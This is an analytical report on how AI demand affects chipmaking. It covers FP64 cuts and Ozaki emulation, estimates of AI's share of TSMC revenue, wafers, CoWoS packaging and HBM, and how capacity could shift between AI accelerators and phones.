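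Nvidia acted on this difference in 2025 with its B300 accelerator. The company removed many of the earlier B200's FP64 units and used the space for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis described this as a commercial decision that would disappoint scientific users. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) puts the reduction in FP64 units at more than 90%.

Most of the figures below come from two papers that take opposite sides on this change, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) and *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). The last column divides arithmetic speed by memory speed.

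| Accelerator | FP64 operations per second | Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | FP64 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 40 trillion | 8 trillion | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 trillion | 8 trillion | 0.16 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 trillion | 22 trillion | 1.5 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 trillion | 23.3 trillion | 0.21 |

Cutting a chip's FP64 speed can slow even programs that were previously limited by memory. Defenders of the cuts point out that memory limits most scientific programs and conclude that slower arithmetic shouldn't matter, but whether memory is the limit depends on the chip. Matsuoka gives the example of a stencil, a calculation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbors and does about half an operation per byte of data. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 trillion operations per second, but its FP64 units can perform only 1.3 trillion, so the program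 runs at a third of the speed the memory would allow. On Rubin, memory would again be the limit.

Świrydowicz and colleagues ran 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks on a recent AMD accelerator and measured 131 routines. Memory limited most of them. The team projected that on newer chips, FP64 arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of the routines on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

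### Emulating the missing precision

The main remedy is to build each precise multiplication out of many crude ones, using the AI circuits that would otherwise sit idle. The Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and his colleagues developed two versions. Ozaki I cuts each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. Ozaki II works with remainders. To multiply 23 by 34, for example, a computer can find the remainders of both numbers after division by 9, 10 and 11, and multiply those instead:

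- For 9, the remainders are 5 and 7. Their product is 35, which leaves 8.
- For 10, the remainders are 3 and 4. Their product is 12, which leaves 2.
- For 11, the remainders are 1 and 1. Their product is 1, which leaves 1.

The only number from 0 to 989 that leaves remainders of 8, 2 and 1 is 782, which is the correct answer. The computer only had to multiply single-digit numbers. Real versions first scale the inputs to whole numbers and use larger divisors. With 8-bit integers, matching double precision takes 15 or 16 divisors.

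FP64 emulation works very well for large matrix multiplications. On a GB300, which contains the B300 chip, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 1.1 trillion FP64 operations per second from the native circuits and 74 trillion from emulation with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The emulated results were bit-for-bit identical on three different GPUs, while native results varied slightly. Gaming cards also benefit because they have little FP64 hardware. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) found that emulation was faster than native FP64 on Nvidia's RTX 5080 at every matrix size tested.

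Świrydowicz and colleagues found that emulation was slower than native FP64 for small matrices on a B200, and that it roughly tripled the memory needed for very large ones. When they rescaled two matrices in a way that should not have changed the product, native FP64 gave the same answer as before, but emulation became badly inaccurate once the numbers covered a wide enough range. Most scientific programs also do little multiplication of large matrices, which dominated only one of the eleven applications and benchmarks. The team estimates that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing.

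All of them work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with strong native FP64, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Matsuoka, who directs the computational science center at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, is more optimistic. He argues that programmers can recast many other routines as 8-bit matrix operations and keep intermediate results on the chip, so that emulation adds little memory traffic. In his model, the B300 and Rubin then match or exceed the older H100 on every workload he studied. But these results are upper bounds that assume carefully engineered software. He concedes that a three-dimensional Fourier transform, common in physics programs, would still take about five to seven times as long on a B300 as it would if memory speed were the only limit. Some calculations on sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, would also run better on the remaining native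 circuits for now.

Both sides accept that emulation can make large matrix multiplication fast enough on the B300, and that the chip's native circuits are too slow for much else. On the disputed routines, the AMD team's measurements of existing programs are better evidence of what a laboratory would get today, while Matsuoka's model gives a reason to expect improvement. Rubin also restores most of the native speed lost in the B300, but because its memory is faster too, the ratio of native speed to memory speed recovers less.

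AMD plans to sell scientists a different chip, the MI430X. AMD (2026) projects that it will perform more than 200 trillion native FP64 operations per second, over six times as many as Rubin, and Świrydowicz and colleagues expect it in 2027. It will also run AI models, so it is hard to classify as an AI chip or a general-purpose one, even by its design. Scientists may therefore still get chips with fast FP64, provided that enough laboratories buy the MI430X for AMD to keep making chips like it.

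## Measuring AI's share of chip revenue, wafers and investment

Published estimates of AI's share of chipmaking run from under 1% to over 90%. Most of them can be right at the same time, because they use different definitions of an AI chip and measure AI's share of different totals, such as all the chips in the world, one company's revenue, or the output of one manufacturing process.

| AI's share of | Share | Year | Source |
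|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold, by number | 0.2% or less | 2026 | Deloitte |
| TSMC's wafers at all nodes | about 2.5% | 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI and TSMC |
| World output of 3-to-5-nanometer wafers | 10–12% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| TSMC's revenue | high teens | 2025 | TSMC |
| Revenue from all chips | about half | 2026 | Deloitte |
| TSMC's N3 wafers | just under 60% | 2026 | Chiam and colleagues |
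| CoWoS packaging capacity | about 87% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |

AI's share of wafers at a given node is the best measure of how much capacity other buyers at that node could get back from AI. AI's share of revenue at the companies that own the fabs best shows how much of chipmakers' income comes from AI. Neither figure is much help in working out who is paying for expansion, which depends on AI's share of added spending.

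Deloitte's estimate that AI brings in half of all chip revenue counts what buyers pay for finished chips. Most of that money never reaches the foundry, so the estimate is a poor measure of AI's share of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic wafers. Nvidia alone took in $193.7 billion from data centers in its fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025. Even if Nvidia had bought all four companies' wafers, they would have cost it less than 4 cents per dollar of data center revenue.

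### TSMC's revenue by product

TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) platform supplied 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while phones supplied 21%. The HPC share is TSMC's most quoted figure, but it includes PC and server processors as well as AI chips.

HPC has grown quickly as a share of TSMC's revenue. It was 46% in early 2024, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). One quarter later it passed half for the first time, reaching 52%, as Abdulkadir (2024) reported in *Earnings call*. AllInvestView's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Earnings Recaps* (2026) puts it at 61% in the first quarter of 2026. The table adds figures from TSMC's later calls and its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

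| Quarter | HPC | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 46% | 38% |
| Q4 2024 | 53% | 35% |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% |

HPC's share of TSMC's revenue dipped in late 2025 even though HPC revenue rose 4% that quarter, because phone revenue rose 11%. The phone share has fallen since then, but allowing for rounding, phone revenue barely changed over the year. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* gives TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 as $33.1 billion, and the phone share of 30% comes to $9.9 billion. A year later, phones brought in 21% of $46.7 billion, or $9.8 billion. HPC revenue rose from $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, accounting for about 95% of TSMC's growth over the year.

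TSMC also gives a narrower figure for AI, but it has changed what the figure covers. In October 2024 it reported on "server AI processors", which, according to AllMind's *TSM Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), were GPUs, accelerators and CPUs that trained or ran AI models, excluding networking chips and AI on phones and PCs. TSMC expected them to supply a mid-teens percentage of 2024 revenue. Three months later it switched to "AI accelerators". The new definition, quoted in On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket*, dropped the CPUs and added the controller chips for HBM. AI accelerators supplied "close to mid-teens percent" of 2024 revenue, so the change seems to have made little difference that year. It would probably matter more now, because AI agents have increased demand for CPUs.

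In 2025, the last full year for which TSMC gave both figures, AI accelerators supplied a high-teens percentage of its revenue, and high-performance computing (HPC) as a whole supplied 58%. Accelerators therefore made up only about a third of HPC revenue.

### From HPC revenue to a range for AI

The 2025 figures allow an estimate of TSMC's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If "high-teens" means 18%, and the full-year share also held in the third quarter of 2025, accelerators brought in about $6.0 billion that quarter and the rest of HPC brought in $12.9 billion. The estimate for a year later depends on how revenue from each part changed.

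| Assumption about Q3 2026 | AI revenue | Share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators made up the same part of HPC as in 2025 | $9.9 billion | 21% |
| Accelerator revenue grew as fast as Nvidia's data center sales | $12.5 billion | 27% |
| AI supplied all of HPC's growth over the year | $18.9 billion | 40% |
| All HPC revenue came from AI | $31.8 billion | 68% |

The lowest estimate is probably too low, since it assumes that the rest of HPC grew as fast as accelerators. The next estimate uses Nvidia's data center sales, which rose 110% over about the same period. Those sales include networking equipment and reflect Nvidia's prices as well as its wafer purchases, so they are only a rough guide to TSMC's accelerator revenue.

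If accelerators did bring in $12.5 billion, the rest of HPC grew by about half, from $12.9 billion to $19.3 billion. PCs and game consoles are unlikely to explain that growth, since Wei told TSMC's investors on the July call that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. In October, according to 张, he said that networking chips and CPUs for AI agents were adding to demand. Most of the extra revenue probably came from other chips for AI data centers, which count as AI if classified by where they are used but not by what they are designed for.

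The 40% estimate includes that growth but leaves out the CPUs and switches that AI data centers were already buying in 2025, so these data centers' full share could be somewhat higher. Accelerators probably account for about a quarter of TSMC's revenue, and AI data centers as a whole for at least two-fifths. The 68% figure also includes chips for PCs, consoles and ordinary servers, so AI's share must be lower than that.

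### How Epoch AI counts wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI avoids the problem of TSMC's categories by working out what went into each accelerator. Its quarterly model covers the four large designers and has six steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type the designers sold, mainly by dividing their revenue by estimated prices.
2. Add chips they had built but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, for example, and Epoch AI converts the GPU part of it into chips by dividing by what each one cost to make. It also adds at least 600,000 of Nvidia's H20 accelerators that US export restrictions had left unsold.
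3. Move each chip back to the time when it used factory capacity. A quarter has 13 weeks, so with a 10-week lag for logic, 10/13 of the logic behind one quarter's sales belongs to the quarter before.
4. Convert the chips into wafers, allowing for dies that fail and for good dies lost in packaging.
5. Estimate world supply. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the market, the world total is 445,000.
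6. Divide the designers' use by the supply, then repeat the calculation many times with different prices, yields and delays drawn at random from plausible ranges. The middle result becomes the estimate.

The formula in step 4 is:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a company makes a million accelerators in a quarter. Each logic wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of accelerators survive packaging. The company needs 1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 50,000 logic wafers. If a CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages, it also needs 1,000,000 ÷ (15 × 0.95), or about 70,000 CoWoS wafers.

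Epoch AI estimates that the world produced nearly 1.1 million 3-to-5-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, while TSMC could package a little under 200,000 CoWoS wafers. The same million accelerators would use about 5% of the logic wafers and more than a third of the packaging capacity. This is why the four designers could take most of the CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about a tenth of the logic wafers.

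### Why Epoch AI's own figures differ

Epoch AI has published three figures for AI's share of CoWoS capacity in 2025: over 90%, about 87%, and 80 to 85%. Its quarterly model explains the two lower figures. The four designers used 99% of capacity in the first quarter, when packaging was very scarce, and then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters as TSMC expanded. The capacity-weighted average for the year is 87%. The 80 to 85% figure, from Epoch AI's introduction to the data, covers the period after the shortage eased.

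The figure of over 90% comes from Epoch AI's separate annual estimate, which uses a smaller total for packaging capacity. It compares the accelerators produced for 2025 with the capacity available from about November 2024 to November 2025, or 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The quarterly model implies about 640,000 wafers for calendar 2025, which includes the year's last weeks, when capacity was highest. The designers' 87% share of that total is about 557,000 wafers, or 92% of the midpoint of the smaller range. The two estimates therefore don't really conflict, though such a close match may be partly luck because they treat inventory differently.

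Estimates of the logic share vary for a similar reason. The annual estimate is based on a 16-week lag and comes to 12% of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The quarterly model is based on a 10-week lag and comes to 10% of about 3.8 million. Both equal roughly 400,000 wafers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, most of them at older nodes or for other products, so accelerators accounted for about 2.5% of the total.

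Judging by TSMC's accounts, even 12% may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $15.3 billion in 2025, with $7.0 billion going to logic and $8.3 billion to CoWoS. TSMC attributes a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue to AI accelerators, which would be $21 to 23 billion. Other designers' accelerators, HBM controllers and testing could account for some of the difference. If the whole difference came from 3-to-5-nanometer wafers, accelerators would have supplied 20 to 23% of TSMC's revenue from those nodes, compared with 11% on Epoch AI's figures. Either way, other products used more than three-quarters of those wafers in 2025.

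Outside estimates agree more closely on memory and packaging. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the HBM market at 69% by value, and the research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%. Epoch AI estimates AMD's use of CoWoS at 55,000 wafers, and JP Morgan estimates it at 52,000. These estimates are less independent than they look, because analysts often start from the same company statements.

The four designers' share can also change when AI's share doesn't. Their part of the HBM market rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, but nearly all HBM was already going to AI in 2024. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers outside the four bought more than a third of HBM by value. Epoch AI links this to Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them 7 million HBM stacks in December alone. Those companies also wanted the memory largely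 for AI chips, and the American designers then took over much of their share.

### Why the N3 share is so much higher

Chiam and colleagues' figure for AI's share in 2026, just under 60%, is much higher than Epoch AI's 10 to 12%, partly because it covers only N3 wafers, while Epoch AI's covers all 3-to-5-nanometer wafers. Chiam and colleagues' wider definition of AI and the move of accelerators to N3 also explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that N3 made up 37% of 3-to-5-nanometer wafers in 2025, so if AI had taken 60% of N3 that year, those wafers would have been only 22% of the combined total.

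There has been real growth as well. Epoch AI thought that Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. If AI takes close to 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, it will have overtaken Apple within a year.

TSMC's revenue by node is a partial check on the model. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 supplied 33% of wafer revenue and the 5-nanometer family 28%. If AI chips used 60% of N3 wafers, sold at the average price, those wafers supplied 20% of TSMC's total wafer revenue. AI chips were also still using 5-nanometer wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of its older Blackwell accelerators, which are made on those wafers, than Rubins during 2026. If AI chips used between a quarter and half of the 5-nanometer wafers, AI's total share would be 27 to 34%, excluding packaging revenue. This fits well with the range estimated from HPC revenue.

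The model's 2026 figure depends partly on phone sales. Chiam and colleagues start with 437,000 N3 wafers for phones and expect phone makers to cut their orders as memory becomes more expensive. In their extreme case, a quarter of those wafers, about 109,000, go to accelerators instead. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped nearly 1.2 million N3 wafers in 2025. If output in 2026 is at least that high, the shift would add no more than nine percentage points to AI's share.

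The forecast of 86% for 2027 depends partly on phone makers moving to N2. If a foundry made 100 wafers on N3 and 60 on N2, and AI companies took 86 of the N3 wafers and 6 of the N2 wafers, they would have 86% of N3 but only 58% of the two nodes together. 张 reports that TSMC expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. AI could therefore dominate N3 while phones and other products keep a large part of leading-edge capacity. A smaller share of N3 for those products would not by itself show that they had fewer advanced wafers.

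### Separating price from volume

Shares of revenue combine how much AI companies buy with how much they pay. When prices move sharply, it helps to split a change in revenue into two parts:

revenue multiple = volume multiple × price multiple

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 369% on only about 4% more bits, so the average price of a bit rose by about 351% (4.69 / 1.04 = 4.51 times its earlier level). The revenue growth therefore reflects scarcity far more than an increase in the amount of memory made. The profits were large enough that Wei told investors in July that he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

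TSMC's growth in 2025 was split more evenly between volume and revenue per wafer. Its revenue rose 35.9% in dollars while wafer shipments rose 16%, so revenue per wafer rose about 17%. Much of that increase probably came from selling more advanced wafers and packaging, not from charging more for the same product.

Bits are also an imperfect measure of volume. Chiam and colleagues estimate that an HBM bit takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as an ordinary DRAM bit, and that the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation. They equate about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 with nearly 80% of HBM demand, which implies that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits. At three to four times the capacity per bit, HBM would take 23 to 28% of DRAM wafers.

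HBM's share of revenue can even move in the opposite direction from its share of wafers. In a hypothetical case where HBM makes up 9% of bits and sells for four times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM, it brings in 28% of DRAM revenue. If the price of ordinary DRAM then rises 4.5-fold while contracts keep the HBM price fixed, HBM's share falls to 8%, even though factory output is unchanged. Something similar has happened. Chiam and colleagues say that ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, because buyers had already agreed HBM prices for the year.

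HBM's share of revenue could fall without AI becoming less important to memory makers, because AI servers also use ordinary DRAM. Each of Nvidia's new Vera CPUs comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as the previous model. AI demand for both HBM and ordinary DRAM has also helped raise the price that everyone else pays for memory.

### AI's share of investment

Revenue shows who is buying chips now. Fabs take years to build, so TSMC's 2026 budget depends largely on what it expects customers to order in 2028 and later. If AI keeps growing faster than TSMC's other markets, AI's share of the budget should be higher than its share of current revenue.

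TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 to 56 billion and raised it to $60 to 64 billion in July. The company's planned split gives these amounts:

| Purpose | Part of budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $42–51 billion |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | about $6 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10–20% | $6–13 billion |

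According to Market Business News, TSMC spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter. It would have to spend over $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its budgeted range.

The budget also doesn't separate AI spending from other spending. Spending on packaging mostly serves AI customers if they continue to use most CoWoS capacity, but the largest item pays for fabs that can make either phone chips or accelerators. TSMC shifts work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, and a tool installed for one customer may later serve another. Dividing the budget between AI and other computing therefore requires choosing a rule for allocating shared costs.

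One simple rule is to divide TSMC's capital budget between AI and other chips in proportion to revenue. TechSoda reports that TSMC's capital spending has stayed at around 30% of revenue over the past three years, so it has risen mostly in step with sales. If revenue grows by 44% in 2026, as TSMC expects, the midpoint of that year's budget would be about 35% of revenue. By this rule, AI's share of the budget would be roughly 27 to 40%, or more if TSMC is building mainly for future AI orders.

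That is an average, and AI's share of the added spending is probably much higher. If AI accounted for a quarter of the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025 and 45% of a $62 billion budget in 2026, spending on AI would rise by $17.7 billion, from $10.2 billion to $27.9 billion. That would be 84% of the $21.1 billion increase in the whole budget.

The split between AI and other customers in this example is invented, but actual revenue growth fits the same pattern, with HPC supplying about 95% of it in the year to the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's longer-term forecasts imply a lower share for accelerators alone. In January it expected total revenue to grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, and accelerator revenue to grow more than twice as fast. At 56% annual growth from 14% of 2024 revenue, accelerators would bring in about $116 billion in 2029, which is 42% of TSMC's revenue that year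 and 56% of its growth since 2024. Wei's July update suggests that both shares may be too low, and they also exclude the CPUs and switches.

The two shares apply to different kinds of slowdown. The average share would be the better guide to what TSMC no longer needed to build if AI companies stopped buying chips altogether. If their purchases only stopped growing, TSMC would mainly lose the reason for its added spending. Investors already expect more of that spending. The average forecast for TSMC's 2027 budget is $75 billion, according to a Bloomberg survey cited by 张.

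AI also accounts for more of the added demand than of total demand at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM uses about a quarter of DRAM wafer capacity by the calculation above, but Chiam and colleagues say it is absorbing most of the increase. The three companies' combined capital spending should not all be counted as AI investment. HBM had reached 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue by the end of 2024, up from about 30% a quarter earlier, and Samsung's investment also covers its foundry business. However, counting only the companies' own funds may miss some AI investment. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them.

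Toolmakers' sales are a useful check on chipmakers' investment, but adding the two together counts the same money twice. When TSMC buys a lithography machine, the purchase appears in both its capital spending and ASML's sales. Tool sales also can't show how much investment is for AI, because the same machine can print an accelerator one week and a phone processor the next. They are more useful for judging the timing of investment. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its capacity to build EUV machines, the type used for leading-edge chips, for 2028. ASML is therefore also investing on the assumption that chipmakers will still be expanding then.

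## Sorting chip inputs into those AI shares and those it uses alone

If AI companies stopped ordering chips, phone and PC makers could use some of the released capacity but not the rest. AI's share of an input is a poor guide to which capacity they could use, because that depends on what else the same factories could make, how soon, and at what cost. Epoch AI describes HBM and advanced packaging as "produced almost exclusively for AI applications", unlike leading-edge logic wafers, which also go into phones, PCs and networking chips. That is right about who buys the finished parts, but a phone maker with no use for HBM can still use the DRAM wafers it is made from.

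### Why a bit of HBM displaces three bits of DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM begin as the same kind of wafer. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company makes both phone memory and DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, on its 1-gamma process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron will use the same process for HBM4E, a version of HBM due in 2027. Micron could therefore have used any wafer it starts for HBM4E to make laptop memory instead.

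According to Micron, one bit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5. This is partly because an HBM die is larger than a DDR5 die that holds the same number of bits. An ordinary DRAM chip has at most 16 data connections, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048, and the circuits behind those connections take up space that could have held memory. Signals also travel up and down the stack through thousands of copper-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias, which leave less room for memory cells.

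The rest of the difference comes from stacking. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, says that Micron puts 12 to 16 layers of memory in each stack. The maker has to thin each die, line it up and bond it to the one below, and a single fault can ruin the good dies in the same stack. A simplified formula combines the two effects:

exchange ratio = a ÷ sⁿ

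Here a is the die area per bit compared with ordinary DRAM, s is the chance of adding a layer without a fault, and n is the number of layers. If an HBM die needs twice the area per bit and each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of success, 69% of stacks work and the ratio is 2.9. With 16 layers, the ratio rises to 3.3. If the die also grows to 2.3 times the area per bit, the ratio reaches 3.7. These inputs are invented, but they show that fairly small changes in area and layer count can move the ratio from three toward four.

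Chiam and colleagues expect roughly that change with HBM4, and a still higher ratio with HBM4E. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as the previous generation. Nvidia also wants each connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second, a speed that memory makers have struggled to reach with acceptable yields. Better yields lower the ratio. S&P Global reports that Micron's HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected by June 2026, though Micron still said the ratio was rising with each generation.

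Many published versions of the ratio come from Micron, which has an interest in explaining why its memory is scarce. Chiam and colleagues' similar estimate gives them some support. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* adds some more, reporting that Micron's management, in its cost guidance, named a higher ratio as one reason for upward pressure on the cost of a DRAM bit.

Each bit of HBM takes the wafer capacity of three to four bits of ordinary DRAM, so making HBM leaves less memory for other buyers. If AI used less HBM and those wafers went to ordinary DRAM, other buyers would gain more bits than AI gave up. A Rubin GPU carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4. At three to one, the same wafers could hold 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. At four to one, they could supply 96 phones.

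The effect is also large across the whole market. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free the wafers used for 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM. That is nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but given the exchange ratio, those wafers would make only 20 to 27% of the HBM that AI companies want. If HBM orders fell by 25% instead, the freed wafers could make 26 to 35 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, or about 7 to 9% of all DRAM demand.

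### How memory makers would switch back

A memory maker can't turn a finished HBM die into laptop memory, because the circuits and connections are different. It has to start new wafers with an ordinary memory design, so the extra supply would take some months to arrive. This is still one of the easier switches in chipmaking, because the company already makes and sells ordinary memory.

At 2026 prices, the switch might not cost the maker much profit, because ordinary DRAM earned about as much as HBM. The gap narrowed at Micron in the quarter that ended in late 2025, when gross margin rose 17 points to 54% in its phone and PC business and 6 points to 66% in its cloud memory business. Chiam and colleagues infer that AI companies would have to pay more than their current contract prices to get additional HBM wafers.

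Those contracts slow a switch between HBM and ordinary DRAM in either direction. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. The high margin on ordinary DRAM also depends on scarcity, so a large move out of HBM would lower DRAM prices, which would help PC buyers but reduce Micron's margin.

The equipment that stacks and tests HBM has fewer other uses. Some high-capacity server memory also uses stacked dies with through-silicon vias, but that market is much smaller. Testers and wafer-thinning machines could probably be used for other memory with some changes, but many of the bonding machines would sit mostly idle. Micron is building a separate HBM packaging plant in Singapore and expects the plant to add meaningfully to supply in 2027. If HBM orders collapsed that year, Micron's DRAM wafers could go into phones, but most of the Singapore plant's HBM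 work would disappear.

### Whether CoWoS has other users

CoWoS had customers before the AI boom. One of the first was Xilinx, now part of AMD, which used it to join several dies into one large FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Fujitsu later used CoWoS to put HBM beside the processors in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Some high-end router chips also need this type of packaging because they use HBM to hold data waiting to be sent.

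None of these markets is large enough to replace AI demand. Most server CPUs don't use CoWoS. AMD has generally placed its server CPU dies on an ordinary substrate, the layered board underneath a chip, and Intel connects its dies with its own method. Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four large AI chip designers took about 13% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, or roughly 83,000 wafers. Some of those wafers were for other companies' AI chips, so FPGAs, CPUs and networking chips together must have used less than that. If the four designers halved their orders, about 30% of the lines would be idle even if every other buyer doubled its orders.

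Epoch AI's "almost exclusively" is therefore a fair description of current demand, though other chips can use the same CoWoS lines. 张 reports that TSMC is expanding CoWoS for AI chips and "other high-performance computing products". New CPU designs could add to that demand, but designing and testing a chip for CoWoS usually takes years.

The lines are also becoming more specialized. *台積電法說四大焦點* (周佳蓉, 2026) reports that CoWoS interposers in volume production now cover up to 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, with yields above 98%. That is about 4,700 square millimeters, compared with roughly 100 for a phone processor. For 2028, TSMC plans a version with 14 times the printable area and room for 20 HBM stacks, far more than any phone needs.

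AI companies also use packaging lines outside TSMC. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes orders moving to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel, whose EMIB method connects dies through small pieces of silicon inside the substrate. Amazon and Google have adopted EMIB to different degrees. Packaging companies also handle ordinary chips, so they can probably reuse floor space and staff more easily than TSMC can.

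More packaging capacity for AI chips can leave fewer wafers for everyone else. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought that CoWoS packaging was getting easier to find and that logic wafers had become the tighter limit. But on TSMC's July call, Wei said the shortage was bigger in packaging, and he welcomed Intel's EMIB packaging because customers could then buy more of TSMC's wafers. If he is right, the packaging shortage has partly protected phone and PC makers by limiting how many logic wafers AI companies can use.

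### Moving N3 wafers between phones and accelerators

Logic wafers have many more possible users. TrendForce lists phones, high-performance computing, cars, connected devices and AI as uses for N3. The AI category includes base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of some HBM stacks, so HBM can take wafers from logic buyers as well as from DRAM buyers. (Micron makes its own.)

Chiam and colleagues estimated what AI companies would gain if TSMC gave them some of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026. The GPU and TPU figures in each row are alternatives and should not be added together.

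| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The 25% case gives only six or seven GPUs per wafer. Each Rubin GPU has two compute dies, both close to the largest size a machine can print, so a wafer has room for about 30 pairs. Either losses are heavy, or the estimate also reserves wafers for the CPUs and switches that go with the GPUs. If it does, using all the wafers for GPUs would produce more than 0.7 million.

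The extra GPUs would also need packaging and memory. At 288 gigabytes each, 0.7 million Rubins would require about 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM, nearly 5% of the 2026 demand implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures. Shifting wafers from phone processors to these GPUs would therefore also tighten the supply of DRAM for phones.

If AI companies instead gave up the same 109,000 wafers, and each wafer held 500 working phone processors, that would supply about 55 million phones. TSMC could start the phone wafers as quickly as GPU wafers, since both designs are already in production and a wafer takes months either way. But phone makers would be slower to order them. AI companies are already waiting for more N3 chips, whereas phone makers plan their models and sales well in advance. In early 2026, they had placed orders expecting phone sales to grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues already saw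 signs of a fall of more than 10% as memory prices rose. Many phone makers were also moving their new models to N2.

A fall in AI demand should make memory cheaper, which would help phone sales recover. Still, phone makers might not want all the released N3 wafers in the first year. Makers of PC and server CPUs could take some of the rest.

The switch would also be less profitable. At invented prices of $40,000 for a GPU and $100 for a phone processor, six GPUs bring in $240,000 and 500 phone processors bring in $50,000. The GPU company can afford to pay much more for the wafer, and it also buys TSMC's packaging. According to Chiam and colleagues, AI customers were getting "clear priority" for N3. MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* quotes Wei as saying, "we do not pick and choose or play favorites among our customers." Both could be partly true,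 since TSMC can honor existing promises to phone makers while giving AI companies most of the new capacity.

N2 should be easier to share at first, because phones and high-performance chips began using it at the same time. In July 2026 an analyst cited TSMC's earlier plan to expand N2 capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said the figure was now larger. At 70%, capacity would nearly triple in two years. Phone makers could use some of the capacity AI companies gave up, but they probably wouldn't fill an expansion of that size.

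### What TSMC's conversion of N5 tools shows

TSMC can also shift some capacity between nodes. On its July 2025 call, TSMC (2025) said that its N7, N5, N3 and N2 nodes had about 85 to 90% of their tools in common. Wei said that moving capacity between them was "not free", but that the shared tools made it much easier. TSMC was using N7 capacity to help make N5 chips and converting some N5 capacity to N3.

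An analyst on that call thought the N5 conversion was mostly complete. TSMC was still converting tools in October 2026, so the conversion is gradual rather than a quick response to new orders. The company has to replace or add the tools that the nodes don't share, check the new line's yield, and give up some N5 output in the meantime.

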